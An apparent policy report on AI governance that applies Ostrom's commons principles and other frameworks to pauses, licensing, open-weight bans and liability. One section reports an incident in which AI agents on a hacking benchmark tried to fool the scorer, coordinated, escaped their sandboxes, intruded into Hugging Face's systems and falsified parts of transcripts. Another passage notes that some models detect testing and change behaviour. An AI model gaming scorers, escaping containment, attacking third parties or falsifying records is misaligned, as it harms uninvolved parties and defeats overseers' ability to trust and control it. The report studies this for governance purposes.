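Maine's lobster stock crashed in the 1920s and 1930s. The state had banned harvesting egg-bearing females in the 1870s, but many fishers scrubbed off the eggs and sold the lobsters. Later the state began to buy these females and mark their tails, and anyone caught selling a marked lobster could be prosecuted. From 1948 the mark was a V-shaped notch, which lasts through two or three moults.

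Fishers then started to notch egg-bearing females themselves and return them to the sea. They enforced the practice by destroying the traps of people who cheated. The stock recovered, and sales reached $186.1 million in 2000.

Green sea urchins off the same coast fared much worse. In the 1980s, fishers from elsewhere depleted them for export before local people took much notice. Ostrom compares these fishers to "roving bandits", fleets that exhaust one stock and move on to the next.

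The notch worked because several conditions held at once. Lobsters survive being thrown back, and most don't migrate to distant harbours. The fishers had lived in the same communities for generations and expected to benefit from a larger stock later. A government that copied the notch for a fish that crosses oceans would probably achieve little, because another fleet would catch the fish its own fishers spared.

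### Seven kinds of rule

Ostrom's earlier tool, the Institutional Analysis and Development framework, describes any setting in which people make decisions that affect one another. *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Ostrom, 2011) says it helps organise diagnosis, analysis and prescription. The analyst identifies who takes part, which positions they hold, what they can do, what they know, how much control they have, which results are possible, and what they gain or lose from each.

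Each of these seven parts has a corresponding kind of rule. The table applies these kinds of rule to the independent verification organisations that the FRONTIER Act would create.

| Kind of rule | Question | Example from the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist? | Developer, verification organisation, Under Secretary, Secretary of Commerce |
| Boundary | Who may take up or leave a role? | A verification organisation needs a licence and must be independent of the AI industry |
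| Choice | What must, may or must not each participant do? | The developer must respond to recommendations within 14 days |
| Information | Who tells whom, and what? | The organisation reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| Aggregation | How do separate decisions combine into a result? | An unfavourable opinion alone doesn't stop a release, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order |
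| Scope | Which results do the rules cover? | Catastrophic risks, but not biased hiring |
| Payoff | What does each result cost or pay the participants? | Daily fines for the developer, and loss of the licence for an organisation that does poor work |

A proposal may cover some of these points in detail and others barely at all. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, has precise information rules but leaves much of the aggregation rule to later regulations. Comparing the seven entries makes such a gap easier to see than reading the bill straight through.

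Ostrom was interested in the rules people actually follow, which she called "rules-in-use". Many fishers ignored Maine's formal ban of the 1870s. An analyst of AI policy therefore also has to ask what a company's engineers do when a deadline approaches, which can't be learned from the text of a law or a safety framework.

### Eight principles from long-lived institutions

Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for ones that described the users, rules and condition of the resource well enough to compare. They recorded details of 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Across the literature they found 27 kinds of boundary rule and 112 kinds of choice rule. Ostrom hoped to learn which rules were associated with success, but the rules varied too much from place to place.

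She then looked for broader features that long-lasting institutions shared and failed ones lacked. She published eight "design principles" in 1990 and later adopted some improvements to the wording:

1. Users know who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the cost.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
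4. The people who monitor the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeated violations.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, institutions at several levels share the work.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed over 100 studies that had assessed the principles, and about two-thirds supported them. This is fairly strong evidence about what lasting institutions have in common, but weaker evidence that adopting the eight features would make a new institution last, since nobody assigned the features to communities at random. Ostrom thought "best practices" might have been a less confusing name for the principles.

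### Fit, interplay and scale

Most of Ostrom's cases were local, while AI development crosses borders. Oran Young, a political scientist who works on international environmental agreements, addressed larger systems in *The Institutional Dimensions of Environmental Change* (2002). He examined three problems he called fit, interplay and scale.

Fit is the match between an institution and what it governs. An agreement that sets catch limits for each species separately fits an ocean badly if the species eat one another. A compute threshold meant to identify dangerous models fits less well as developers achieve the same capabilities with less training compute.

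Interplay is the effect of one institution on another. It is horizontal when the institutions are at the same level and vertical when they are at different levels. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would interact horizontally, because both would give federal officials emergency powers over frontier models. When a federal law overrides state audits, the interplay is vertical. Some interplay happens because the underlying problems are connected, but politicians also create it deliberately by using one institution to strengthen or weaken another.

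Scale is about whether lessons from one level hold at another. The state of Maine backed the lobster fishers, and its courts could punish anyone caught selling a notched lobster. No comparable body has authority over the United States and China. A harbour community's success is therefore weak evidence that two governments could monitor each other's training runs, even if both wanted to.

### Whose effort determines the result?

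In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes international problems by whose effort determines the result. If five countries make efforts of 2, 4, 4, 5 and 9 units, the result could depend on the total (24), the largest effort (9) or the smallest (2). One more unit from any country raises the total, but only the strongest country can raise the largest effort that way, and only the weakest can raise the smallest. A government that knows which measure matters can decide whom to help or pressure.

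Limiting climate change depends largely on total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Suppose a unit of effort costs one country 3 and gives each of five countries, including that one, a benefit of 1. The total benefit is 5, but the country making the effort gets only 1, so each country prefers to free-ride by leaving the work to others. Reducing AI-assisted fraud is similar, since every bank, phone company and online shop that improves its checks prevents some losses, but none prevents most of them.

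Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, because one successful mission protects everyone. A similar example in AI is a reliable test of whether a model is deceiving its evaluators. If one laboratory developed and published such a test, every other developer and regulator could use it. Such efforts need somebody with the skill and enough reason to pay for the work, but they don't need agreement among all countries.

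Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because the virus could have spread again from any country where it survived. Keeping the weights of a dangerous model out of circulation also depends on the weakest participant, because a single developer can defeat the effort by publishing an equivalent model.

The comparison with smallpox has a limit. A poor country that struggled to vaccinate its people still wanted to be rid of the disease, so richer countries could solve the problem by paying for vaccines. A developer may publish weights to win customers or prestige, and may not think the model is dangerous. This case better fits mutual restraint, which Barrett treats as a separate type of problem in which countries have to refrain from doing something.

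One AI problem can also contain several of Barrett's types. A single company can write the repair for a software flaw, but thousands of hospitals then have to install it. A government that paid only for finding flaws would solve the part that depends on the single best effort, but it would not get the repairs installed.

### A diagnosis made for AI

Curl and Rozenshtein wrote their seven design factors for lawmakers working on AI, so theirs is the most direct of these frameworks. They tell lawmakers to consider:

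- whether to prevent harm or respond to it
- whether to weaken attackers or strengthen defenders
- how a measure affects the concentration of power
- how much context is needed to recognise the harm
- whether anyone can enforce the rule
- who could prevent the harm most cheaply
- whether regulation is the right tool at all

Prevention is more valuable when harm is fast or irreversible, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and can easily restrict too much. Developers initially pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to customers. If the law responds only after harm occurs, victims bear the loss first and may need money and lawyers to recover it. Lawsuits can therefore work for a company with a large, obvious loss but not for thousands of people who each lost a little.

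On the second factor, Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences rather than restricting attackers where possible, because restrictions encourage workarounds, concentrate power in whoever enforces them and can damage useful capabilities. They accept that some threats, such as nuclear weapons, leave no such choice.

Their fourth factor includes the claim that "upstream" interventions, on chips, cloud computing and data, are blunter than those closer to the user. A chip seller can't tell satire from disinformation, whereas a platform may know how somebody presented a video and to whom. Sexual images of children are an exception because they are harmful in any context. But rules closer to the user require somebody to monitor individual uses, and the companies best placed to do this may lack the money or motive.

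The claim is convincing for chips but less so for data. Limiting access to new measurements of which mutations help a virus spread would act well upstream but affect only a few researchers. Chip rules can also target particular buyers, as the November rule on Chinese companies does, but they distinguish poorly between uses. A rule seems to be blunter when the restricted input serves more purposes, and chips serve nearly all of them.

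Curl and Rozenshtein judge enforcement by asking whether anyone can observe compliance, which agency has the authority, skill and budget to act, and whether the consequences would deter violators. They warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it burdens honest companies and gives the public a false sense of safety. Alternatives include technical standards, investment in defences, antitrust cases and government purchasing, which can reward safer products without banning less safe ones.

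The seven factors often conflict, and Curl and Rozenshtein give no formula for weighing them. Two lawmakers could agree on the answer for every factor and still choose differently because one cares more about concentrated power and the other about catastrophic misuse. Using the framework would at least help them identify that disagreement.

### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ostrom's eight principles to AI resources that communities hold in common. He distinguishes five layers: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Crossing the layers with the principles gives a grid of 40 cells. The examples include data cooperatives, public supercomputers and BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer.

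He finds graduated sanctions weak in several of these arrangements. Without mild penalties, a group must either ignore a breach or lose a member. In federated learning, organisations such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their raw data, and if one of them misbehaves, the others can usually only expel it. Large data cooperatives struggle to audit their members, and the communities that maintain open-source software and benchmarks can do little more than shun an offender.

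Many of the communities also govern themselves less than Ostrom's did. For example, the planned US National AI Research Resource would share public computing power with researchers, but administrators would decide who is eligible and how much they get. Garrido-Merchán argues that sharing only one layer achieves little, because a group that shares a model's weights may still depend on a few companies for chips and on undisclosed training data.

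Copying model weights leaves the original intact, so they do not look like a common-pool resource. Garrido-Merchán argues that the labour needed to document, host and maintain them can still run short. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2022), which draws on Ostrom to study abundant resources, similarly rejects the idea that abundance simply leaves governments with less to do.

The argument works well for benchmarks. If developers train their models on a benchmark's test questions, its scores become less informative for everyone else, so careless use depletes a shared resource. For weights, the argument explains why a community might neglect a model it values. It has little bearing on the fear that people will misuse a dangerous model, since the copies they would misuse work without maintenance.

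*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the principles within companies that use AI agents. It treats them as "alignment operators", meaning rules that change the agents' incentives so that they benefit from cooperating. The model is based on the idea that competition within a group can reward selfishness, while competition between groups rewards cooperation. The work is mainly theoretical, and it concerns an easier case than competition between developers because a company can impose rules on its own agents without their consent.

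### Do the lessons transfer?

Governing AI differs from managing a lobster fishery, and the differences depend on which group in AI is being governed. The table compares lobster fishers with two such groups.

| Question | Maine lobster fishers | Frontier developers | People who download weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one user leave less for others? | Yes | Yes for chips, no for published methods | No |
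| Can the group keep others out? | Largely, through harbour territories | Partly, because training needs many chips | No |
| Do the users know one another? | Yes, often for generations | Mostly, because there are few of them | Rarely |
| Can they see a violation? | Often, because the notch is visible | Only if a company discloses it or admits inspectors | Rarely |
| Who suffers when somebody behaves badly? | Mainly the fishers | Often outsiders | Often outsiders |

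Frontier developers resemble the fishers in that they are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and depend on chips that somebody can count. But they lack a signal as simple as the notch, since rivals can't check figures such as OpenAI's promised perplexity scores.

People who download weights are closer to the roving bandits because they are numerous, mobile and often anonymous, and can act before local institutions respond. Even this comparison is imperfect, because copying weights does not use them up the way a bandit fleet eventually exhausts the stock.

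The last row of the table is the most serious obstacle. Lobster fishers monitor one another because they would lose their livelihoods if the stock collapsed, but AI developers may bear only a small part of the harm their models cause. A club of leading developers could have clear membership, mutual inspections and quick ways to settle disputes, and still agree to run risks that the public would reject. Ostrom's third principle requires the people affected by the rules to have a say in them, and for frontier AI those people could include almost everyone.

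Ostrom allowed for effects that cross a system's boundaries. Her list of variables includes harm to other systems, and she notes that changes elsewhere in the ecosystem left Maine's lobster fishery more exposed to an epidemic, a risk the fishers' rules could not address alone. But her design principles came from communities whose main problem was protecting something they all used. Where outsiders bear most of the harm, the same principles can help a group cooperate well without protecting those outsiders.

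Graduated sanctions also depend on the community being able to survive the first offence. A fisher who keeps one notched lobster does little damage, and a warning may be enough. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, a larger penalty for the second offence comes too late. Mild penalties could still apply to earlier breaches, such as filing an incident report late or refusing an auditor access, if somebody notices them before the serious harm occurs.

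### One authority or many?

Ostrom's work is also the main inspiration for polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities have overlapping responsibilities. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where reformers saw a chaotic mixture of local governments and wanted to merge them. The three scholars argued that independent authorities might work together as a system, but that one had to check whether they did.

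Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied policing in several American cities and found that the best size for an organisation depended on its task. No large central department they studied performed better across several measures than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. However, metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few organisations provided services such as crime laboratories and radio communication.

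AI governance could divide work in a similar way. Testing a frontier model for hacking ability requires rare skills and expensive equipment, so a few laboratories could do it for everyone. A medical regulator knows more about how doctors use a diagnostic tool, and a school authority knows more about its pupils. Separate authorities can also try different rules without exposing the whole country to one mistake.

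Several authorities can provide redundancy too. If three regulators each have an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5 percent. But if all three rely on the same developer report, and it leaves the problem out, the chance may be close to zero. Adding authorities helps much less than it appears to if they don't have separate sources of information.

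Critics object that when authority is divided, each body can assume another will act. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, for example, the news took nine days to pass through the Australian government. A single responsible office might have recognised its importance sooner, although most of the delay came before OpenAI's report.

Polycentric governance may also favour the strongest actors. In the metropolitan studies, residents who disliked their local services could move to another town, which encouraged governments to improve. AI companies can often move more easily than the people they might harm, so governments may compete to attract them by weakening regulation. A large company can also afford lawyers and lobbyists in every capital, while a small company or a victims' group has to choose where to focus.

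Strong governments have a similar advantage over weak ones, so an arrangement with many authorities on paper may have only one or two with real power. Utah was formally free to pass its AI bill, but the bill failed after the White House opposed it. The US could restrict Anthropic's models worldwide, while smaller countries whose hospitals or banks might use them had no say.

Centralisation has its own problems, because lobbyists need to influence only one authority, and its mistakes apply everywhere. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the same dilemma within the industry. Several developers may catch one another's errors, but competition can push them to spend less on safety, and regulators find dozens of companies harder to monitor than three. However, a few dominant companies may gain enough political influence to weaken their own supervision.

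The objection to polycentric governance is strongest for problems where the outcome depends on the weakest participant. If one lenient jurisdiction allows a company to publish a dangerous model, strict rules elsewhere do little to contain it. Where harm stays mostly local, as with a faulty hiring tool, a lenient regulator mainly fails its own residents. A common minimum standard that local authorities can exceed is a reasonable compromise, but someone still needs enough power to enforce it.

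### Questions to ask about a proposal

The following questions are this report's synthesis of the frameworks, and none of the scholars discussed here proposed them as a set.

- Does the rule act on the cause of the harm or on a proxy, and how quickly will the proxy become outdated?
- Does success depend on everyone's total effort, on the best effort or on the weakest participant?
- What would the people and companies involved do without the rule, and where could the activity move because of it?
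- Who can detect a violation without relying on the violator's own account?
- Who bears the harm, and can they influence the rules?
- Would a first violation leave time to correct the problem?
- Which other rules does the proposal depend on or weaken, and who decides when they conflict?
- Who can change the rule when the technology changes, and what would prompt them to do it?

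## What does diagnosis say about pausing, licensing and restricting weights?

Each proposal has several versions, and the answers depend on the version. The table therefore compares three hypothetical American laws: one that halts training above a compute threshold, one that requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model, and one that bans publishing the weights of models above a stated capability level. The verdicts in this section are this report's own unless attributed to someone else.

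| Question | Pause | Licence | Ban on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Developers in the US | Developers in the US, and foreign ones that do business there | Developers in the US; hosts, if the law names them |
| Whom does it leave free? | Foreign developers, and anyone training below the threshold | Firms that distil or fine-tune; internal use, if only release needs a licence | Foreign developers, and anyone who already has a copy |
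| Does it act on a cause or a proxy? | A proxy, compute, which goes out of date within a few years | Partly a proxy: test results and company procedures | A proxy: scores on capability tests |
| Who can observe a breach? | Cloud providers and inspectors, if the run is large | Mostly the developer, unless outsiders have access | Anyone, because publication is public |
| What sanction follows? | Fines, prison or loss of the technology | Loss of the licence, and fines | Fines, which don't recall the copies |
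| Who has to take part? | Every developer near the frontier, or perhaps most | Most developers for everyday harms, all for catastrophic ones | Every developer able to build an equivalent model |
| Does a first breach leave time to respond? | Some, because training takes months | Yes before release, less afterwards | Almost none |
| Who bears the harm, and do they have a say? | Potentially everyone, but only Americans elect Congress | The public, though developers help write the standards | Victims of misuse anywhere, most of whom have no say |
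| Which other measures does it need? | Chip controls and foreign agreements | Agreed tests and competent auditors | Similar rules abroad, or defences that use the delay |
| Who can update it? | Congress or a new department | The licensing agency | Whoever defines the capability level |

### Pausing: who else has to stop?

The decisive weakness of a domestic pause is that developers abroad can use the time to catch up. Research on treaties suggests a way to address this. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) starts from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign country to join an agreement. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the standard models, stable agreements have few members because each country prefers to let others bear the cost. A ratification threshold can help, because the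 treaty then binds nobody until enough countries have joined. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause, made in June, works similarly.

For AI, a fairly small number of countries may be enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that 33 countries sign (China and the NATO members) and that the other states are much less able to develop frontier models.

Whether a pause needs every signatory to comply depends on how one classifies the problem, which in turn depends on how dangerous the technology is. AI Impacts (2016) classed nuclear non-proliferation as mutual restraint. One more nuclear state makes the world more dangerous, but other states' restraint still has value. If AI is similar, a pause would help even if only most developers took part. But if a single uncontrolled system could cause a global catastrophe, one developer could defeat the whole effort.

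Compliance also gets harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that both agree to pause. The follower normally advances partly by learning from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. But if the stock of chips grows during the pause, a secret project that starts later can reach the frozen frontier faster. A project that would take 12 months with the chips available at the start would take only three with four times as many chips a year later, and inspections every six months could miss it entirely.

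In Gan's model, the agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one example, this condition holds until month 18.9. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but the finding that the condition eventually fails is convincing, and it suggests that a long pause needs a limit on hardware as well as on training. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a useful test for comparing designs, which favors the agreement that gives the first country to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race.

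*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives a condition under which the leading country would keep a pause that its rival also keeps:

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

Here, winning the race safely has a value of 1, losing it has a value W lower than winning, and a catastrophe has a value of −C. P is the leader's chance of winning if both countries behave alike, s is the chance that a race ends safely, and B measures the advantage of racing alone. Suppose W is 1, P is 0.6 and racing alone doubles the leader's odds. If the leader thinks a race has a 90 percent chance of ending safely, it should pause if C is at least 1, so that a catastrophe is at least as bad as winning is good. If it thinks the chance is 99 percent, C has to be at least 19. Two governments with the same interests could therefore choose differently if one is more optimistic about safety.

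The formula also implies that a leader with a larger lead has less to gain from cheating. With P at 0.9 and s at 90 percent, the leader should pause no matter how small C is. This applies only if the rival pauses too.

Besides detecting violations, an agreement needs a way to respond to a country that openly breaks it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on diplomacy and economic sanctions first, then stronger measures if these fail. Some evidence supports starting with trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a finding by Hoffman and colleagues that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. A coalition could, for instance, close its markets to models from a country that broke the pause.

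Scholars disagree most about pauses that companies adopt by themselves. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which offers its own framework for diagnosing coordination failures, cites the 2023 open letter as evidence that recognising a danger cannot overcome competitive pressure. Ostrom's experiments suggest that small groups can coordinate better than this implies if they communicate.

A newer model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), supports a position in between. Two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause if their models are only slightly too advanced for current safety methods, and both race if their models are far too advanced. Firms would therefore be least likely to pause voluntarily when a pause was most needed. This is a reason to stop early, despite the research benefits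 of stopping late.

### Licensing: what would an applicant have to prove?

Licensing works somewhat better across borders, because a government can refuse foreign companies access to its market. The decisive weakness of licensing is that there is no accepted test for whether a frontier model is safe.

More disclosure may not be enough for regulators to assess some frontier models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements, from those covering criminal sentencing software to frontier developers' voluntary commitments. The sentencing software is hard to examine mainly because its maker keeps it secret, so a court could fix the problem by ordering disclosure. Some frontier models, however, can detect testing and change their behaviour, so even a regulator with full access may get misleading results.

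The frameworks suggest licensing things an inspector can observe, such as how a company isolates its models during tests and who can stop a run. A licence should also apply to the developer rather than to each model above a threshold, so that it covers small models that turn out to be dangerous and models the company never releases.

Two frameworks lead to different choices of inspector. Ostrom's principle that monitors should answer to the users favours an industry body if the users are AI developers. Rost asks whether the people affected by decisions can challenge and overturn them, which favours a public body. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, similarly objects to industry-led oversight because companies that profit from AI would help decide how much risk society accepts. She adds that US antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down.

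Rost's question fits frontier AI better because, unlike in Ostrom's fisheries, outsiders would pay for lax monitoring.

Ostrom's preference for many overlapping institutions has a similar limit. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that this model fits the governance of commercial AI reasonably well, but not the competition between states over strategic systems. Overlapping regulators are therefore more plausible for licensing medical chatbots than for enforcing an international pause.

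### Restricting weights: a ban or a delay?

A breach of a ban on publishing weights is easy to see, but by then the release cannot be undone. The ban's decisive weakness is that any capable developer it doesn't cover can defeat it.

Barrett's analysis suggests that a unilateral ban would achieve almost nothing for this reason. Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer supports a more favourable view, because even a few months' delay has value if defenders use it. Barrett and Toner address different questions, and which question is better depends on the harm, since a delay helps more against hacking than against biological threats.

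The fix is therefore either to cover nearly every capable developer or to replace the ban with a delay and a plan for using the extra time. Garrido-Merchán suggests that communities that share models combine licence terms, contribution records and reputation to create penalties milder than expulsion. These could discourage a company from taking a shared model without giving anything back, but they wouldn't deter an anonymous criminal.

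### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and ran the models as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that public users encounter to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents working on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to communicate with one another, escaped their isolation, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An internal research prototype did most of this, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, also took part.

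Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. The RubyGems attack happened earlier, but its source became public only in September.

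OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In response to another alert on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system but resumed its hacking tests two days later. The leaders handling the response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

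Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

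OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's handling of the case, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The investigators took no payment, but they acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

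The next table shows what each instrument might have done. Only the EU and California rules were law at the time.

| Instrument | Whom it would have bound | Before the intrusion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on training above 10^26 operations | OpenAI, if the prototype was that large | Could have prevented the prototype's training | Could have stopped further training |
| Licence to release a model | OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 Sol | No effect on the prototype | Could have suspended Sol |
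| Licence for the developer | OpenAI | Could have required better isolation during tests | Could have stopped all such tests |
| Ban on publishing or using some open weights | Developers, hosts and users of those models | No effect | Could have slowed Hugging Face's response |
| FRONTIER Act's 72-hour notice | OpenAI | Perhaps a notice by 8 July | A notice by 23 July |
| EU duty to report serious incidents | OpenAI, probably because of Sol | No effect | A report to the EU's AI Office |
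| California's SB 53 | Nobody, according to a state official | No effect | No report required |

The pause would have helped only if it had covered the prototype, whose training compute isn't public. A pause conditional on warning signs would have fit better, but somebody would have had to recognise them. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for security alerts might have stopped the June test, depending on how serious the alert looked at the time.

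A release licence would have covered the less important of the two models. It might also have led to more tests of this kind, since a regulator would want to know how well a model can hack before approving its release. Licensing the developer would have been more useful if the conditions had covered the safety of the tests.

Officials could have received notice under the FRONTIER Act before the intrusion only if the problem found on 5 July already counted as a loss of control. They would then have had about three days to understand what OpenAI's own responders had missed.

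A restriction on open weights would not have bound OpenAI, because neither model had open weights, but it could have affected the victim, Hugging Face. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, after hosted models blocked its requests. Running the model on its own machines also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. A ban on using Chinese models would have removed this option.

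OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, though it wasn't entirely clear that the law required this. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The European Commission's guidelines also include serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol probably brought the case within the law, so an identical intrusion by the prototype alone might not have required a report.

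In California, an emergency-services official told a hearing in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four incident categories require physical harm. LawAI recommends that developers report observable events, such as a model escaping its controls, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It also wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models and to include near misses.

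Criminal law is uncertain too. LawAI sees a plausible case under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but courts would have to decide what a company intended when its agents acted without instructions.

Legislators from California, New York and Illinois had few legal duties to rely on, so in September they asked AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. An independent investigator would be more useful if the developer could not rule out questions.

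### Can diagnosis predict failure?

Diagnosis can predict some failures easily. Anyone who read SB 53 carefully before July could have worked out that it would probably not cover a break-in that injured nobody. But this prediction depends only on what the law covers, so a good lawyer could make it without a theory of institutions.

The diagnosis in *The Tragedy of Productivity* does not predict much about how companies will behave, because it can be read in two ways. The paper appeared in December 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work. Those pauses refute the claim that companies never slow down voluntarily while they have competitors, but not the weaker claim that the industry as a whole never stops for long.

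Hindsight also makes diagnosis look better than it is, because it makes the June alert seem an obvious reason to stop the test. Judging that decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing. If only one in 500 preceded a serious incident, a rule to stop every time would be very disruptive, though it might still be justified.

Rost at least states what would count against the paper's conclusions, such as an arrangement for highly capable AI in which disclosure was enough to restore oversight. The Hugging Face investigation provides mixed evidence on this point. With more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, outsiders could reconstruct much of what the agents did and why. However, agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis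 to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

Rost was the only person who rated the six arrangements, so other analysts would need to rate the same cases without seeing Rost's answers. If their ratings differed widely, the questions would be measuring the analyst as much as the institution. The more capable systems in the sample also tended to have weaker institutions, so it is unclear whether capability or weak institutions caused the problems.

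To test diagnosis in general fairly, analysts would need to write down their predictions before a rule takes effect and compare them with a simple alternative. Suppose they predict whether the restricted activity will move elsewhere under each of 20 new rules, and it moves in 16 cases. Always predicting "yes" would be right 16 times, so a framework that gets 15 right hasn't improved on that, even if its explanations sound sensible.

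The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies offers an early test of diagnosis. Asking where the activity could move suggests that customers will split their work among unconnected data centres or rent capacity inside the United States, unless officials close those routes. That prediction will have failed if Chinese companies' rented compute falls by half by the end of 2027 and neither route has grown. It would also count against this section's verdicts if a voluntary pause held for a year without outside monitoring while a rival pulled ahead, or if no foreign developer undermined a unilateral ban on publishing weights for several years.

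## When do instruments strengthen or weaken each other?

Pausing, licensing and restricting model weights each leave gaps that another instrument might fill. But a second instrument adds protection only if it catches cases the first one misses. Two audits that rely on the same company records, for example, may overlook the same problem. A second instrument can also stop the first one from working, as when an export control makes the restricted country less willing to sign an agreement.

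### Safety rules and liability

Economists have closely studied one pair of instruments, safety rules that apply before an accident and liability for the harm afterwards. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares them in a simple model where a company spends an amount x on precautions. Spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that would cause harm h. Society does best if the company minimises the sum of its spending and the expected harm, x + p(x)h. The company should therefore keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm.

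Liability alone leads to less spending than this because victims may not sue and a company can't pay more than it owns. If q is the probability of a lawsuit and y is the company's assets, the company minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe and would face a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit. It would take precautions as if the harm were only $50 billion.

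Each company knows how much harm it could do (h), but the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry. Under regulation alone, the regulator therefore sets one standard for every company, based on the average h. Companies that could do little harm then spend too much on precautions, and those that could do the most harm spend too little.

If companies must meet a safety standard and also pay for harm they cause, fear of lawsuits may lead the more dangerous ones to spend more on safety than the standard requires. The regulator can then lower the standard, which saves the safer companies some needless expense.

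Shavell gives an example in which companies could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with equal numbers at each level. His figures correspond to p(x) = e^(−x/10), where p(x) is the probability of harm when a company spends x dollars on precautions. The ideal spending for a company that could cause h dollars of harm is therefore 10 × ln(h/10), which ranges from about $69 to $92. A regulator that relied on a standard alone would require every company to spend $86.12. The table shows how the best policy changes as liability gets weaker.

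| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better policy if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Whose spending the standard raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Companies that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 | Every company |

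In the last case, liability would lead even the most dangerous company to spend only about $80. The standard already requires more than that, so liability adds nothing.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers well. Victims may not know whom to sue (RubyGems didn't know for four months), and no developer could pay for the damage from a severe pandemic.

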